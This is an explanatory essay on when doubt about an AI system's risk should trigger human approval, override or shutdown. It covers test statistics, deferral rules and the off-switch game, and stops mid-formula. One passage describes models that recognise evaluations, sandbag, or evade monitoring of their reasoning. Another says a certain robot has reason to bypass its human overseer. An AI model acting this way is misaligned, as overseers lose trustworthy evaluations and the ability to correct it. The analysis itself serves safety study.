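# When unresolved uncertainty about an AI system's risk should require human intervention

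## What does it mean for remaining doubt to trigger human intervention?

Human intervention in an AI system is any act by which a person approves, overrides, stops or withholds the system or one of its actions. Laws and company policies often require intervention when a certain condition, called the trigger, is met. The simplest triggers are visible problems, such as an accident or a wrong output. Doubt is a harder kind of trigger, because it requires people to step in when nobody has yet shown that the system is safe enough, even though nobody has shown that it is dangerous. Testing always leaves some doubt, so whoever writes the rule must decide how much doubt requires intervention and when that requirement ends.

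Suppose a medical practice uses an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, to renew repeat prescriptions. For each request, the agent checks the patient's record, blood tests and other medicines, then prepares a renewal for a doctor to read and sign. After 300 renewals, nobody has found an error. The supplier proposes that the doctor stop signing each renewal and instead review a sample every Friday. The doctor objects that 300 is not many, but can't identify a fault in the agent when the supplier asks for one.

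They disagree about who has to prove what. If the doctor must point to a fault to keep the right to approve, the clean record means the doctor steps back. If the supplier must show that harmful renewals are rarer than some agreed rate, 300 may be far too few. "No known error" is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wrong dose can take months to do visible damage, and a doctor signing the two-hundredth near-identical form may have approved a bad one.

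### Risk, residual risk and residual uncertainty

The European Commission's *Article 3*, which lists the definitions in the EU AI Act (the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence), defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safeguards. For the prescription agent, these might include a dose limit, an automatic check for drug interactions and the pharmacist at the counter. The Act does not require residual risk to be zero. *Article 9*, the provision on risk management, cited here from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy, requires someone to judge it acceptable, both for each hazard and for the system overall.

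That judgement rests on an estimate, which may be poor. Residual uncertainty is what people still do not know about the size of the residual risk after testing and analysis. Burton and McDermid (2023) distinguish the two in *Closing the gaps*, a report on the safety of automated driving. They describe the aim as keeping residual risk at an acceptable level despite the residual uncertainty, while also working to reduce that uncertainty.

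Two systems can have the same estimated risk but very different uncertainty. Suppose a large hospital group uses a rival agent, and the best estimate for both agents is one harmful renewal in 10,000. The hospital group's estimate comes from auditors who followed up two million renewals and found 200 harmful ones. The practice's estimate comes from the supplier's simulations, supported by the 300 clean renewals. Those 300 add very little evidence. If renewals are independent and the true rate is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing no harm in 300 is 0.9999³⁰⁰, or about 97%. If the true rate is ten times worse, the chance is 0.999³⁰⁰, which is still about 74%. The clean record therefore favours the better rate by only 1.3 to 1. The hospital group's auditors can dismiss the worse rate because it would have produced about 2,000 harmful renewals instead of 200.

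Hill (2019) gives a simple version of the same contrast, using two urns that each hold 100 balls, some black and some white. An observer has drawn two balls from the first urn, putting each back, and one was black, while half of the million balls drawn the same way from the second were black. The natural degree of belief that the next ball is black is one half for both urns, but there is far more evidence behind it for the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) explains that philosophers call the amount of evidence its weight and distinguish it from its balance, which is the direction in which the evidence points.

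People disagree about whether weight should matter to a decision. Someone who only maximises expected value has no reason to treat the urns differently for a single draw, or the hospital and the practice differently for a single renewal. But the doctor who steps back is deciding about the next 50,000 renewals. An error rate of one in 10,000 would mean about five harmed patients, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean about fifty, and the practice cannot yet tell which rate it faces. It can find out by continuing to check. Another month of checking would teach the hospital almost nothing, but it could change the practice's decision.

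Not all of the doubt is about rates. Burton and McDermid separate three sources of it, which carry over easily to prescribing:

- Specification uncertainty is doubt about what safe behaviour would be. Nobody may have settled what the agent should do for a patient who needs the drug but has stopped coming to check-ups.
- Technical uncertainty is doubt about how the system will perform, for example when it meets a badly scanned hospital letter unlike anything in the tests.
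- Assurance uncertainty is doubt about the evidence and the argument built on it. The supplier's simulated patients may be healthier than the real ones.

They add that people can express some uncertainty as a probability and some only as scenarios, and are unaware of the rest. A trigger based solely on error rates covers only the first kind. The other two need another rule, such as automatically returning to the doctor any kind of case that the tests left out.

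### Approving, overriding, stopping and withholding

Approval comes before an action. The renewal does not reach the pharmacy until the doctor signs it. A strict version appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the AI Act's provision on human oversight: an organisation using remote biometric identification may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some policing and border uses. The same article covers two further kinds of intervention. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to halt the system through a stop button or something similar. (These duties are not yet in force. According to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's guide to the recent amendments, the rules for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III apply from 2 December 2027.)

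An override replaces or reverses a particular decision while the system is in use. For example, the doctor changes the dose or cancels a renewal the agent has already sent. An override works only while the decision can still be reversed, so approval matters most for actions that nobody can undo.

A stop halts the whole system, and Article 14 specifies that the system must come to rest in a safe state, where it can do no further harm. For the prescription agent, a safe state means that requests pass to a person who can deal with them, because just switching it off would harm patients who then ran out of insulin or epilepsy drugs. Somebody has to arrange this handover beforehand.

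Withholding means that people keep a system out of use, or at an earlier stage decline to train or release it. The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) advises that a system which needs frequent intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its makers have dealt with the underlying risks. The checklist comes from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU institutions' use of personal data.

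*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines intervention more narrowly, as a temporary exception after which the automated process resumes. For example, a driver might pause automatic parking to let a group of small children pass. This definition excludes emergency stops and lasting changes to the system. The broader sense is more useful for discussing triggers, but Herrmann's distinction makes it clear that an override leaves the agent unchanged, so the next patient with the same problem will get the same bad renewal.

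Approvals and overrides usually concern a single action, while stopping and withholding concern the whole system, so they require different evidence. To approve one renewal of warfarin, a blood thinner, the doctor needs the patient's latest clotting test. To decide whether the agent may renew warfarin unsupervised, someone needs error rates across many patients. Even if the agent's average error rate is low, its decision about an unusual patient still needs review. And a system can be bad even when each renewal is defensible, for instance if it keeps renewing sleeping pills that a doctor would have tapered off.

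Decisions at the two levels affect each other. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations record and analyse every override, and a rising count is a reason to examine the whole system. A decision about the system can also settle in advance which single actions need a person. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026), a paper on the security of AI agents, proposes that people sort actions beforehand into those that an agent may take alone because they are minor or reversible, those that need review first, and those that nobody may delegate. An agent defending a computer network might block suspicious traffic briefly by itself, but need an operator's confirmation to change the access rules permanently. By the same logic, the prescription agent could renew a week's supply of a mild drug alone and leave a three-month supply of opioids to the doctor.

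### The parts of a trigger

To be usable, a rule such as "intervene when the risk is too uncertain" must also specify what people measure, what the limit is, what happens while the matter is unsettled, who decides, and what ends the intervention.

For the measure, Burton and McDermid recommend a set of indicators chosen when the system goes into use, since accident counts alone build up slowly and depend on where the vehicles drive. For the agent, these could include how often doctors correct a renewal and how often patients come to harm. The system's own confidence, with a handover to the doctor whenever it drops, is an obvious candidate but a poor sole measure. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends showing operators a confidence score, but warns against assuming that systems can reliably assess their own limits or will hand over control when a case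 is unusual. Dykstra likewise notes that the confidence current AI systems express is only weakly related to their reliability.

The limit needs both a rate and a level of statistical confidence that the evidence must reach. Burton and McDermid, for example, cite a target rate for automated vehicles of one hazardous event in ten million hours. Without a required confidence level, the practice could claim to be under a limit of one harmful renewal in 10,000 after only 300 renewals without harm, because the observed rate would be zero. To reach 95% confidence, it would need roughly 30,000 renewals in a row without harm.

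Most of the argument about doubt is over the default, meaning what happens before the data are conclusive. Burton and McDermid describe a British proposal for automated vehicles in which a regulator first approves a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the vehicle is safe enough for its stated use. A second regulator then monitors the accident data and acts if the rate exceeds the target. Until the data show an excess, the vehicles keep driving. A trigger based on doubt reverses this default, so people keep intervening until the data show that the rate is below the limit. Even with the same measure and limit, the doctor would stop signing today under the first rule but continue under the second. A practical argument for the first rule is that much of the evidence can come only from real use. Its drawback is the harm that occurs before the accident count is high enough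 to be conclusive, and the extent of that harm depends heavily on how bad a single failure can be.

Dykstra rules out letting the agent itself decide. Accountable people must set the bounds in advance and in writing, and the agent works within them. The supplier in the hypothetical case is also a questionable judge because it has something to sell.

Setting an end matters because doubt, unlike an accident, has no natural one. Dykstra uses a residual unknown register for this, a list of everything that remains untested or unexplained. Each entry leads to a consequence, such as further tests, a narrower deployment or referral to a higher authority. Entries can expire, since an unknown that people tolerate in an emergency may be unacceptable in permanent use. Permission should also narrow again when the evidence weakens, usually because a new version of the model has replaced the one the old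 record describes.

The practice's complete rule might require the doctor to approve every renewal until independent auditors have followed 30,000 renewals without finding harm. The medical director would then decide, drug by drug, whether that requirement can end. It would return whenever the supplier replaced the model or the auditors found a serious error.

### Conditions for a meaningful intervention

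A trigger can work perfectly and still summon a person who cannot change anything. Dykstra considers intervention meaningful only if the person has the authority, time and evidence to act, and a working interface through which their decision takes effect. Someone who lacks these becomes what Dykstra calls a liability sink, a person who takes the blame for a system they had no real chance to control.

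*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives an older list, in which an overseer is effective if and only if the person has causal power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own conduct, and intentions that fit the role. The two lists overlap a good deal, since authority and a working interface together make up causal power, and evidence supplies the knowledge. Sterz and colleagues do not list time as a separate condition, but they show that the other conditions fail without it. A person with a few seconds cannot understand a warning, and an override that is available for a split second gives them no real power to intervene.

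Each condition can fail in practice. In 2020 Ofqual, the English exams regulator, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that Ofqual's external advisory group had no authority to change how the algorithm was applied. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), illustrates a lack of time with the example of catching a flight, where a decision can take effect before any reviewer can reach it.

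Missing evidence is harder to notice. If the doctor sees only the agent's own summary and two buttons, the doctor's signature adds nothing, because any mistake the agent made in reading the blood tests will also be in the summary. The doctor needs the test results themselves. A person may also lack the means to act. Sterz and colleagues describe "pseudo-options", the most obvious being a stop button that does not work. Organisations can also make an option unusable when the equipment works. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, each with a different level of support. Advisers could formally override it, but the EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads and little training, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

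The last condition is the right intentions, which Sterz and colleagues insist on and Dykstra's list omits. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax data against welfare claims and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and understanding to reject a notice, at least in theory, but their targets rewarded the number of notices issued, and many approved them without proper review. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that better-designed jobs make the right intentions more likely. In practice, intentions are hard to separate from authority. The EDPS checklist gives operators the right to halt an entire system on suspicion, "without risk of reprisal", but a doctor whose pay depends on the number of renewals signed per hour effectively lacks that right.

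## How much risk stays unverified after testing?

The prescription practice needed about 30,000 renewals without harm to claim with 95% confidence that the harm rate was below one in 10,000. That number comes from the rule of three, which medical researchers use when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. After n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. The rule works for any test that ends in pass or fail, including tests of AI systems.

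### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and no trial influences another. The chance of passing one trial is 1 − p, so the chance of passing all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

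After 1,000 clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%, or one failure in 333. After 8,000, it is 0.0375%, or one in about 2,700. If a company then lets the system handle a million requests a month, the 8,000 passes are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 375 failures a month. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of trials, so a limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the practice would need about 47,000 renewals instead of 30,000.

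*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that when harmful outputs are rare, sampling a model often produces none of them. The lower bound on their rate is then zero, so a clean record doesn't show that a system is dangerous, either.

"95% confidence" means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of producing such a clean record (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). People often misread it as a 95% probability that the system is better than the bound. That probability also depends on what people had reason to believe about the system before the tests.

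### Rare and grave failures

For common, minor errors, a bound of 3/n on the failure rate is often good enough. It can be inadequate when a single failure can kill, because the tolerable rate is then very low. How to choose that rate is a separate problem.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's death rate is no higher, it would have to be driven 275 million miles without a death, which is 3 divided by the human death rate per mile. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than only showing that it is no higher than the human rate, would take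 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. Injuries are some seventy times as common as deaths, so a few million miles would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher. A test programme can therefore be long enough to establish this for injuries while providing almost no evidence about deaths.

Aviation sets much stricter limits. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours for civil aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

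In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software at about this level. For a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission, the average time to a failure is about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies side by side reduces the wait to 114 years. The one exception they found was systems that receive few inputs and can process each one quickly. A system that gets one input a day and handles it in a tenth of a second would need only 1.3 years of testing. This exception might help with testing AI models, which developers can run many times in parallel, but Butler and Finelli add that someone must also establish whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. For the prescription agent, it could mean following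 a patient for months.

Fixing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the remaining ones rarely cause failures. In one set of test data that Littlewood and Strigini analyse, testing time grew almost twelvefold while the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. They also cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running.

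Computing has become much cheaper since then. In their short retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now simulate far more tests, but say this leaves doubt about the test equipment and the method for judging which answers are correct. They also say that the limit on what anyone can verify depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required, and that their earlier paper is commonly misread as setting a fixed numerical limit.

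*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies similar reasoning to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. However many trials a budget allows, there is a harm rate below which finding no harm is not informative evidence of safety. When the true rate may be that low, the paper recommends that the field stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence.

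### What prior evidence can add

Other evidence might include a design review, a mathematical proof about one component or the record of similar systems. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with test results by starting from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate before testing. Few assessors can honestly specify a full prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less, such as "I am 90% confident that the system meets its design goal". The assessor then takes the most pessimistic conclusion from all the priors that fit this statement.

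Zhao and colleagues apply the method to Kalra and Paddock's car. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that the car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver. That confidence could come from a simple backup that stops the car, uses no machine learning and can be verified by conventional methods. The method assigns the other 10% to a car only just worse than a human driver, since that is the unacceptable car most likely to pass the tests. If p is the human fatality rate per mile and ε is the design goal, n miles without a death multiply the odds that the car meets the goal by about e^(n(p − ε)). The odds start at 9 to 1 and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so they only have to roughly double, which takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts with 10% confidence has to raise the odds 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

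The reduction in required miles therefore comes from the prior. By the same formula, an assessor who was already 95% confident that the system met the design goal would need no miles. The method at least makes this dependence visible, so the debate can focus, as it should, on the reasons for the 90% confidence. However, no amount of clean driving can justify a claim stricter than the design goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about any higher level of safety.

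Strong prior confidence in a system is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose method has succeeded on every previous product. For someone who starts with no knowledge of the method's success rate, the chance that the next product also succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes, so after five successes there is a one in seven chance that the sixth product falls short. This estimate assumes that the sixth product resembles the others, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software products. For the prescription agent, engineers could verify a dose limit written in ordinary code. They could then be confident that the agent wouldn't exceed the limit, but not that it wouldn't renew the wrong drug at a permitted dose.

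### Why the formula flatters AI systems

Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, quotes Strigini as endorsing Kalra and Paddock's conclusion. Strigini notes that the conclusion assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. The rule of three also requires independent trials. AI systems fit all of these conditions poorly, usually in ways that make the record look better than it is.

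Failures often come in clusters, so test results may not be independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, give the example of a car that makes several mistakes in a row after a sudden change in driving conditions. Similarly, if a developer's 8,000 prompts are really 80 situations, each worded 100 ways, and the model behaves the same way in every wording, there are only 80 independent trials. The bound on the failure rate is then about 3.7%, a hundred times higher than it appeared. Salako and Zhao also find that an assessor who doubts independence can sometimes have less confidence after a perfect record than after one with a few failures. A long run without failures could occur because the system is reliable or because the tests all resemble each other.

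Suppose harm can reach a patient only if three safeguards all fail: the agent's dose limit, its interaction check and the pharmacist. Each has passed 1,000 tests, which puts an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on its failure rate. Multiplying the three bounds gives 27 in a billion, but this is valid only if the failures are independent, and a strange patient record may well cause all three to fail. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) reports an earlier result that doesn't assume independence. It allows the assessor only to add up the tests, so the bound on all three failing together is 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000.

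The bound on failure risk also depends on what counts as one trial. An agent that takes 100 steps to finish a task has 100 chances to fail. If the bound is 0.0375% per step, it is about 3.7% for the whole task.

Test results cover only the inputs that testers chose, and real patients and people who try to misuse the agent will send others. Burton and McDermid consider it inevitable that complex automated systems enter use before all the conditions that can make them fail have been discovered. Data from real use help, but they also have gaps. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car. If the log records that the monitor was wrong but not whether it missed a danger or braked unnecessarily, even an assessor who tries to use the data cautiously can reach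 dangerously optimistic conclusions. Interventions also hide part of the evidence. When the car brakes and nobody is hurt, or when a doctor cancels a renewal, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise.

Strictly, testing must start again from zero for each new version of a system. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much of the old version's record can count toward the new one. Suppose the old version of the car has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is 99% confident that the new version is no worse, it still needs to drive about 19 million miles. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, more than the old version did, because the assessor has replaced a strong belief that the car meets its design goal with a weak belief that the new version is no worse than the old. AI developers may replace a model within months, and 80% may be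 a reasonable level of confidence that an update has made nothing worse.

**Test awareness.** An AI model might perform better in a test than in real use if it can tell the two apart. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's published account of how it manages severe risks, describes three tiers of loss-of-control risk. Even the lowest tier includes models that can understand, if prompted, that they are being evaluated, and that may subtly underperform when instructed. In the highest tier, monitoring a model and its written reasoning can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory, and they describe abilities, not how often any model uses them.

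Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those. Only 800 of the 8,000 trials then provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the bound rises from one in 2,700 to one in 267. If the model recognises every test, it will have a clean record whether or not it is safe, so the record provides no information about its safety. Testers rarely know what fraction of tests a model recognises. Combining many kinds of test may not help much. The paper on red-team evaluations shows that if a model first infers that it is being tested and then adopts a single strategy for all the tests, the combined results can provide no more information than that one choice of strategy. The paper leaves open how much more testers could learn by adapting their probes to the model's responses.

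### What a capability test can establish

The tests described so far measure how often a system does harm. Developers also test what a model is able to do, for example whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. A model that solves a test problem has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that it did not solve the problem with that prompt, those tools and that number of attempts. Someone else may do better with the same model by rephrasing the request, adding scaffolding (software that gives a model tools, memory and a plan of work), or trying again. A model that succeeds in 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

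OpenAI treats a one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound. It also says that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, the level at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. Both positions can hold only if the model falls so far short of the threshold, after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, that better methods would be unlikely to close the gap. How companies respond when they cannot rule out a threshold is more a question of policy than of measurement.

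A written test can also overstate a danger, because a model's ability does not necessarily carry over to the person using it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) examined this in a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. At the time, leading language models were outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 of them internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that represent the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence.

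Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main measure, so there was no sign of an advantage from AI. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Models often produced wrong genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

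This is good evidence that high scores on written tests did not translate into comparable success in the lab, but much weaker evidence that the models gave no help. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It also tested models from mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. These models are therefore unlikely to have tripled the beginners' chance of success, but they may have doubled it.

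## How can the point at which a person must step in be calculated?

Whether an upper bound of one failure in 2,700 is acceptable for an action depends on how much harm a failure would do, how much time and money a check takes, and how often the check works. Decision theory combines these into a break-even probability of harm, above which it is worth having a person review the action.

### The expected-loss rule

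Suppose a person can check an action before it takes effect. Let p be the chance that the action is harmful and L the loss if it goes ahead. The catch rate q is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, so review avoids an average loss of p × q × L. It costs c in the reviewer's time. The reviewer also wrongly blocks a share f of the good actions, at a cost of B each. Review is worthwhile when

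p × q × L > c + (1 − p) × f × B

For example, suppose an AI agent makes small changes to an online shop's servers, and a bad change takes the shop offline and costs $200,000. An engineer can check a change for $50 of working time. The check catches 80% of bad changes but also blocks 2% of good ones, each of which would have saved the shop $500. If p is the probability that a change is bad, review is worth its cost when p × 160,000 > 50 + (1 − p) × 10, which means p must be above 60/160,010, or about 1 in 2,670.

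The shop needs a precise estimate of p only near that point. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023), a paper on passing hard cases from one model to another, shows that the penalty for wrongly handing over a case, or wrongly keeping it, grows with the difference between the two models' error rates. Similarly, the shop loses more from a wrong decision the further p is from that point. An unnecessary review wastes about $7 if the true chance of harm is 1 in 3,000, while skipping a review loses about $1,540 if the chance is 1 in 100.

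The rule is related to Chow's rule, published in 1970, which determines when a classifier (software that sorts cases into categories) should decline to decide. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) state Chow's rule using a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for a refusal. The classifier should refuse whenever the probability that its most likely answer is correct is 1 − c or lower. If the penalty for refusing is 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure.

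Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to refusing and doesn't account for whether the person who takes over will do any better. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) gives the more general version: the system hands a case over if the expert's expected loss is lower than its own by at least the cost of calling the expert. Substituting the engineer's missed faults and wrongful blocks for the expert's loss gives the rule above. With a perfect engineer, this rule reduces to Chow's, and the threshold is 50/200,000, or 1 in 4,000. The real engineer's mistakes raise it to 1 in 2,670.

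The p in the formula is the probability that a particular action causes harm, not the average across all actions. Suppose 90% of the agent's changes are routine, with a 1 in 50,000 chance of harm, and the other 10% are unusual, with a 1 in 500 chance. Checking an unusual change is worth $260 more than it costs, but if the average of about 1 in 4,600 were used for every change, the formula would not call for any checks.

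Sorting actions this way requires an estimate for each one, and those estimates contain errors. *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which tests its method on remote-sensing images, shows that Chow's rule does not give the best balance between errors and refusals when the probabilities are inaccurate. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of case. For the prescription agent, that could mean a stricter limit for warfarin than for hay fever tablets.

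### When a clean record ends the review

Suppose the shop's engineer has checked n changes and found none bad. One estimate of p is the average failure rate under a uniform prior, which treats every rate as equally likely at the start. This average is 1/(n + 2), as in the example of the developer's sixth product. It falls below 1 in 2,670 after about 2,700 changes with no failures, and review ends. A more cautious shop could wait until the 95% upper bound on p, about 3/n by the rule of three, falls below the same threshold, which takes about 8,000 changes with no failures.

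Both shops have the same record and face the same costs. The cautious one pays for 5,300 more reviews at about $60 each, including the cost of wrongful blocks, or $320,000. If the agent is harmless, the shop spends this money only because it is uncertain. Using the upper bound has the same effect as tripling the loss. A shop that used the average estimate but put the cost of a bad change at $600,000 would also stop reviewing after 8,000 trials. At 99% confidence, the cautious shop would stop after about 12,300. Choosing a confidence level is therefore partly a decision about how much weight to give the harm.

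The average estimate also depends heavily on the prior when no failures have been observed. Under the Jeffreys prior, another common choice that puts more weight on very low and very high rates, review would end after only about 1,330 trials without a failure.

Even someone who cares only about expected value has a reason to continue reviewing past 2,700 trials, though they might see the extra $320,000 as waste. At that point a review is worth, on average, exactly what it costs, so a few more add no net cost and also provide information. If one of them reveals a bad change, the average estimate doubles to about 1 in 1,330, and each further review is then worth $60 more than it costs. This argument assumes that people learn of bad changes through review, which is more often true of wrong doses than of a shop going offline.

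### When the reviewer is poor

If the engineer catches only 10% of bad changes, review prevents much less harm and the threshold rises to 60/20,010, or about 1 in 330. By the average estimate, review would then end after about 330 clean trials instead of 2,700. The agent is no safer than before and review has only become less worthwhile, but someone who applied the formula mechanically would remove the check and let the agent run unsupervised.

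The formula compares only two options, reviewing the action and letting it through. The shop can also withhold the change, but it then loses the $500 that a good change would have saved. Withholding a change is cheaper than running it unchecked once p exceeds about 1 in 400. At that level, an unchecked change costs $500 on average, a withheld one costs $499, and one reviewed by the poor engineer costs $510. The cheapest choice at each level of risk is as follows.

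| Engineer's catch rate | Let the change through | Review it | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | below 1 in 2,670 | from 1 in 2,670 to 1 in 92 | above 1 in 92 |
| 10% | below 1 in 400 | never | above 1 in 400 |

At these prices, review can be the best option only if the engineer catches more than about 12% of bad changes. Even a good reviewer should not be the only safeguard at high levels of risk, because as the risk rises, the 20% of bad changes that the engineer misses end up costing more than the agent saves.

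A reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. Their specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. If the engineer's rate of wrongful blocks rose by the same 11 percentage points, from 2% to 13%, the threshold would rise from 1 in 2,670 to about 1 in 1,390.

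Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks whether the expert's recent answers were correct and hands over fewer cases when the expert's accuracy falls. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it was more accurate than methods that assume the expert's accuracy is constant, though the experts were simulated. In use, it can observe the expert's accuracy only on the cases it hands over. When the expert tires, it leaves more decisions to the machine. That may well maximise accuracy when only one expert is available, but where errors are grave, it would be better to call in a rested expert.

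### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

If the shop's engineers could reverse any bad change within minutes for $2,000, the threshold would be about 1 in 27, and hardly any change would need approval in advance. When harm is irreversible, more changes need approval, because the full loss stays in the formula and people cannot correct the decision once they know more.

A one-off decision shows how much that chance can be worth. Suppose a company can release a system now or test it for another year. There is a 95% chance that the system brings $10 million in benefits and a 5% chance that it causes $100 million in irreversible harm. Releasing it now would gain $4.5 million on average, so a simple comparison of expected benefit and harm favours release. Waiting would gain more if the year of testing revealed whether the system was harmful and the delay cost $1 million in lost benefits.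 The company would then release the system only if it was safe, for an average gain of 0.95 × $9 million, or $8.55 million. Even if testing had only a 50% chance of detecting a harmful system, waiting would gain about $6 million on average.

If the company could instead withdraw a bad system after $5 million of harm, immediate release would be worth $9.25 million and waiting would be a mistake. Waiting would also be a mistake if the year produced no new evidence, so a delay needs a plan for what people will learn from it.

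### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies the same choice from the machine's side. A robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either permit it or press the off switch. The robot aims to maximise the person's benefit but is uncertain whether the action would benefit them.

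Suppose the robot estimates a 90% chance that the action will gain the person $100 and a 10% chance that it will cost them $500. Acting at once is worth $90 − $50, or $40 on average, and switching off is worth nothing. If the robot waits, and the person knows whether the action would gain or lose money, they will allow it only if it would gain money. Waiting is therefore worth $90 on average, $50 more than acting at once, because the person prevents the loss.

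Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that when the person decides rationally, waiting for their decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, and is strictly better if the action could be either good or bad. The person's decision gives the robot information, and free information never lowers the expected value of a decision. If lightning tripped the switch at random, the shutdown would carry no information about the action, so the robot would not have this reason to leave the switch working.

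Human error weakens the result. In the example, if the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, waiting is worth 90 − 140e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below about 36%. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good should wait only if the person is wrong less than about 5% of the time. If the robot is completely certain, any chance of human error is a reason to bypass the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch.

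They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about the value of the action follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The gain from waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

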